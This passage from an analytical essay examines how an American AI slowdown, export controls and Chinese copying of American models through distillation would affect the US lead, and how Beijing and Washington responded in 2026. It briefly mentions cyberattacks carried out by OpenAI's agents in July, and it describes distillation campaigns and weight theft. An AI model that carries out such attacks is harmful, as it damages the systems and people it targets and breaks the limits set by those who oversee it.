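| Share of computing power that American developers give up | Remaining advantage | Lead without copying | Lead if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
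| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 4.9 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.25 months |
| Seven-eighths | 2 times | 3.25 months | 1.6 months |

American developers could give up half their computing power and keep three-quarters of their lead. This fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. The estimate holds if copying closes a fixed share of the gap. If copying instead always closed 6.5 months of the gap, giving up three-quarters of the computing power would leave no lead. A fixed share, as in Gan's catch-up model, seems more likely because a follower has less left to copy as it gets closer.

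The table also shows the long run, after both countries have adjusted, and is based on a past pattern. As AI models do more of the research, more computing power also means more researchers. Each halving of computing power could then set a country back by much more than 3.25 months.

The same arithmetic shows why people who want to slow down also ask for export controls. Halving China's computing power would add 3.25 months to the lead the United States would have without copying, the same amount it would lose by halving its own. Anthropic has argued that stricter controls and an end to distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. On IFP's figures, ending all copying would bring the lead to 13 months, and a 24-month lead would require the United States to have about 170 times as much computing power as China.

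### Ways China could catch up anyway

Chinese companies are good at getting more from fewer chips. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November and claimed that a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. If having fewer chips makes Chinese engineers more inventive, their progress might continue whatever American companies do. ChinaTalk's writer is unconvinced, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and American laboratories can adopt Chinese ideas. Many Chinese companies publish their models openly, which makes their ideas easier to adopt.

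Ideas in AI can spread quickly even when little information about them is public. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small team of academics came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Once a laboratory has shown that something is possible, others know that it is worth trying. An American slowdown would mean fewer such discoveries for Chinese researchers to learn from, but they could still use the ones they already know about.

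Coding is a harder problem for the optimistic view. American companies can hide how a model reasons, but not what it does on a customer's computer, such as which files it edits and which tests it runs. Chinese developers can train on those actions and use the tests to check whether the code works. Coding also seems to be what they most want to copy. Alibaba's campaign against Anthropic's models involved 151 million exchanges and focused on software engineering and long tasks.

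AI research is mostly software work, so a model that codes well can help build its own successor. The article in the Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who can sometimes go faster than the boat ahead but never overtakes it. China may become able to overtake if its laboratories have already copied enough coding skill to speed up their own research. An American slowdown would then come too late to hold them back much. They would still need chips, their scarcest resource, to run the experiments.

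American companies can't rely on their defences for long either. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through computers abroad, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have shown that a model can reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to copy. Theft would be worse, because a thief who gets a model's weights has the whole model, even if its developer hasn't released it.

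Some supporters of an international agreement oppose an early American slowdown because it would use up lead time that the United States could not use again later. If the United States is seven months ahead and uses four of those months now, it will have only three left when AI becomes far more dangerous and a pause would do the most good. China would also slow down somewhat without new American models to copy, but mostly early on, when it mattered less. A closer race would also leave both countries less time for safety work at the end.

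This is a serious objection, and its strength depends on when extra time is most useful. Amodei thinks researchers can already learn a great deal from today's models about how AI goes wrong, so time is valuable now. He writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he accepts that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead without letting Chinese projects pull ahead. If Chinese developers didn't slow down at all, a lead of seven to nine months would not be enough to gain that year or two. He therefore needs a larger lead, an agreement with China, or Chinese developers who slow down when American companies do.

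Nobody seems to know how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer. When tests show China behind, people cite its engineers, electricity or data as reasons not to slow down. Qian thinks none of these would matter much during a slowdown. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power can't make up for missing chips. If any Chinese strength counts as a reason to delay a slowdown, no lead will be large enough.

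China also may not be trying to take the lead soon. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China would stay a year or two behind in AI and try to make better use of the technology while it catches up in chip production, which it expects to take about ten years. A government with that plan has less reason to rush when its rival slows down. But China might have chosen the plan because leading looked impossible, in which case an American slowdown could change its mind.

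### Restraint and export controls in the same essay

In September 2026, the Chinese government had to respond to a slowdown proposal from Amodei, not from the American government. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that, in his essay, Amodei called for a shared slowdown and limits on chip sales to China, and asked Washington to stop chip smuggling, prevent distillation and keep democracies' lead "as large as possible".

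Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, replied two days later that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. He wanted all parties to promote AI's "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). In his published remarks, he did not address the idea of slowing down or Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators.

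Guo reacted in much the same way in January 2025, when nobody was offering restraint and the Biden administration had tightened export controls on AI chips and models. SHINE's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions* reports that he accused the United States of trying to preserve its hegemony and raised the prospect of a new Cold War in technology. Export controls can therefore provoke this kind of reaction without any slowdown. They also fit the complaint by the Global Times, a state newspaper, about Amodei's "containment provisions".

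But some Chinese commentators rejected the slowdown too. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes several of them. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said a leader who finds it hard to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of danger an excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming advantage. Dropping the request for export controls probably wouldn't have satisfied either of them.

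These commentators objected that the restraint was insincere rather than offensive. Ma's prediction was too strong, since several AI companies did delay models or stop training that autumn, but it was reasonable at the time because Amodei had asked for a shared slowdown without announcing one at Anthropic. State newspapers choose whom to quote, so these comments are better evidence of which interpretation the authorities were happy to publish than of what Chinese officials believed.

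Amodei was also unlikely to reassure Beijing. In July his company urged tighter export controls and accused Chinese rivals of closing the gap by copying, as Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Days before the essay, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China threatened countermeasures if the United States used such accusations to contain Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). On the day Amodei's essay appeared, a senior Chinese security official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold others back. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports both essays. The timing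 makes it unlikely that the official was replying to Amodei.

The export controls probably caused more offence than the proposed slowdown, but the evidence is inconclusive. Beijing has reacted to controls alone and to the two combined, but never to a slowdown alone. Anthropic's later steps didn't separate them either, because Amodei repeated in November that the United States should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

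This combination makes a slowdown safer for the United States and less reassuring for China. The controls help protect the American lead that a slowdown would reduce, but a Chinese official can reasonably see them as an attempt to weaken China while American companies slow down. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* defends the combination, arguing that China is more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. That may be right if Beijing cooperates because it has little hope of winning, but a larger American lead would make cooperation less likely if Beijing has to feel secure first. China can also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers depend on.

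### Other Chinese views

Some Chinese experts were more open to acting together. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the commerce ministry, criticised American zero-sum thinking in the same Global Times article, but he also said that no country can handle AI's challenges alone and called for coordination, especially among major economies. The Fudan University analysis of a joint, verified suspension went further, but neither it nor Zhou's call was an official offer.

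Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* gives two explanations from the press. One is that Zhang wanted to avoid angering the White House, and the other is that he thought copying Claude could narrow the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance overtake it. If the second is right, Zhang gave up a shortcut to compete better, so the ban is weak evidence about whether Chinese companies would slow down. Moonshot came closer to a safety limit when it removed cyberattack material from its training data.

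No Chinese company or official publicly offered to match an American slowdown that autumn. Nor did the American government give them one to match.

### What the governments did next

Trump and Xi nevertheless made some progress when they met in September. Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The channel doesn't require either government to slow down, but it could let one explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack.

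The agreement came less than two weeks after the essay, but the two leaders already expected to discuss AI before Amodei published it, and their governments had held formal talks on AI in 2024. American restraint can't have persuaded Xi, because the United States had shown none. The companies' warnings may have made AI more prominent at the meeting. The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents in July may have done so too, and they would have alarmed both governments even if Amodei had written nothing.

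On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers running restricted models abroad, but not using them through websites or apps. Technology that is already public is exempt. The ministry gave the prevention of misuse as one aim, but the draft is probably not a response to American restraint. Thorbecke's article *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (2026) said in July, at least two months before the essay, that Beijing was reportedly considering limits on foreign access to its best models. The draft also restricts who gets Chinese technology without slowing its development.

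The American government tightened its own controls on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. A new rule requires licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Operators that already do so must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule responded to more than the autumn's events, since the White House had already accused Moonshot in the summer of training its Kimi K3 model on banned chips in Thailand, according to a Council on Foreign Relations discussion of the model.

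Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. It has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on Huawei's chips. He called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can support long training runs.

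The chip rule will make it harder to learn how American restraint affects Chinese progress. It took effect while Anthropic was delaying its next training run, and shortly after American companies had made their models harder to copy. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the cause could be fewer chips, less copying or fewer new American models to follow. If they catch up, the cause may be the American delays or better Huawei chips than expected.

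Researchers could separate some of these causes by comparing Chinese companies. The chip rule should hurt Moonshot and Alibaba most, because they rent so much computing power abroad. Better defences against copying should hurt ByteDance least, if its laboratory obeys Zhang's ban. If ByteDance also slowed when American companies released fewer models, that would suggest Chinese developers follow American ideas even when they don't copy American outputs.
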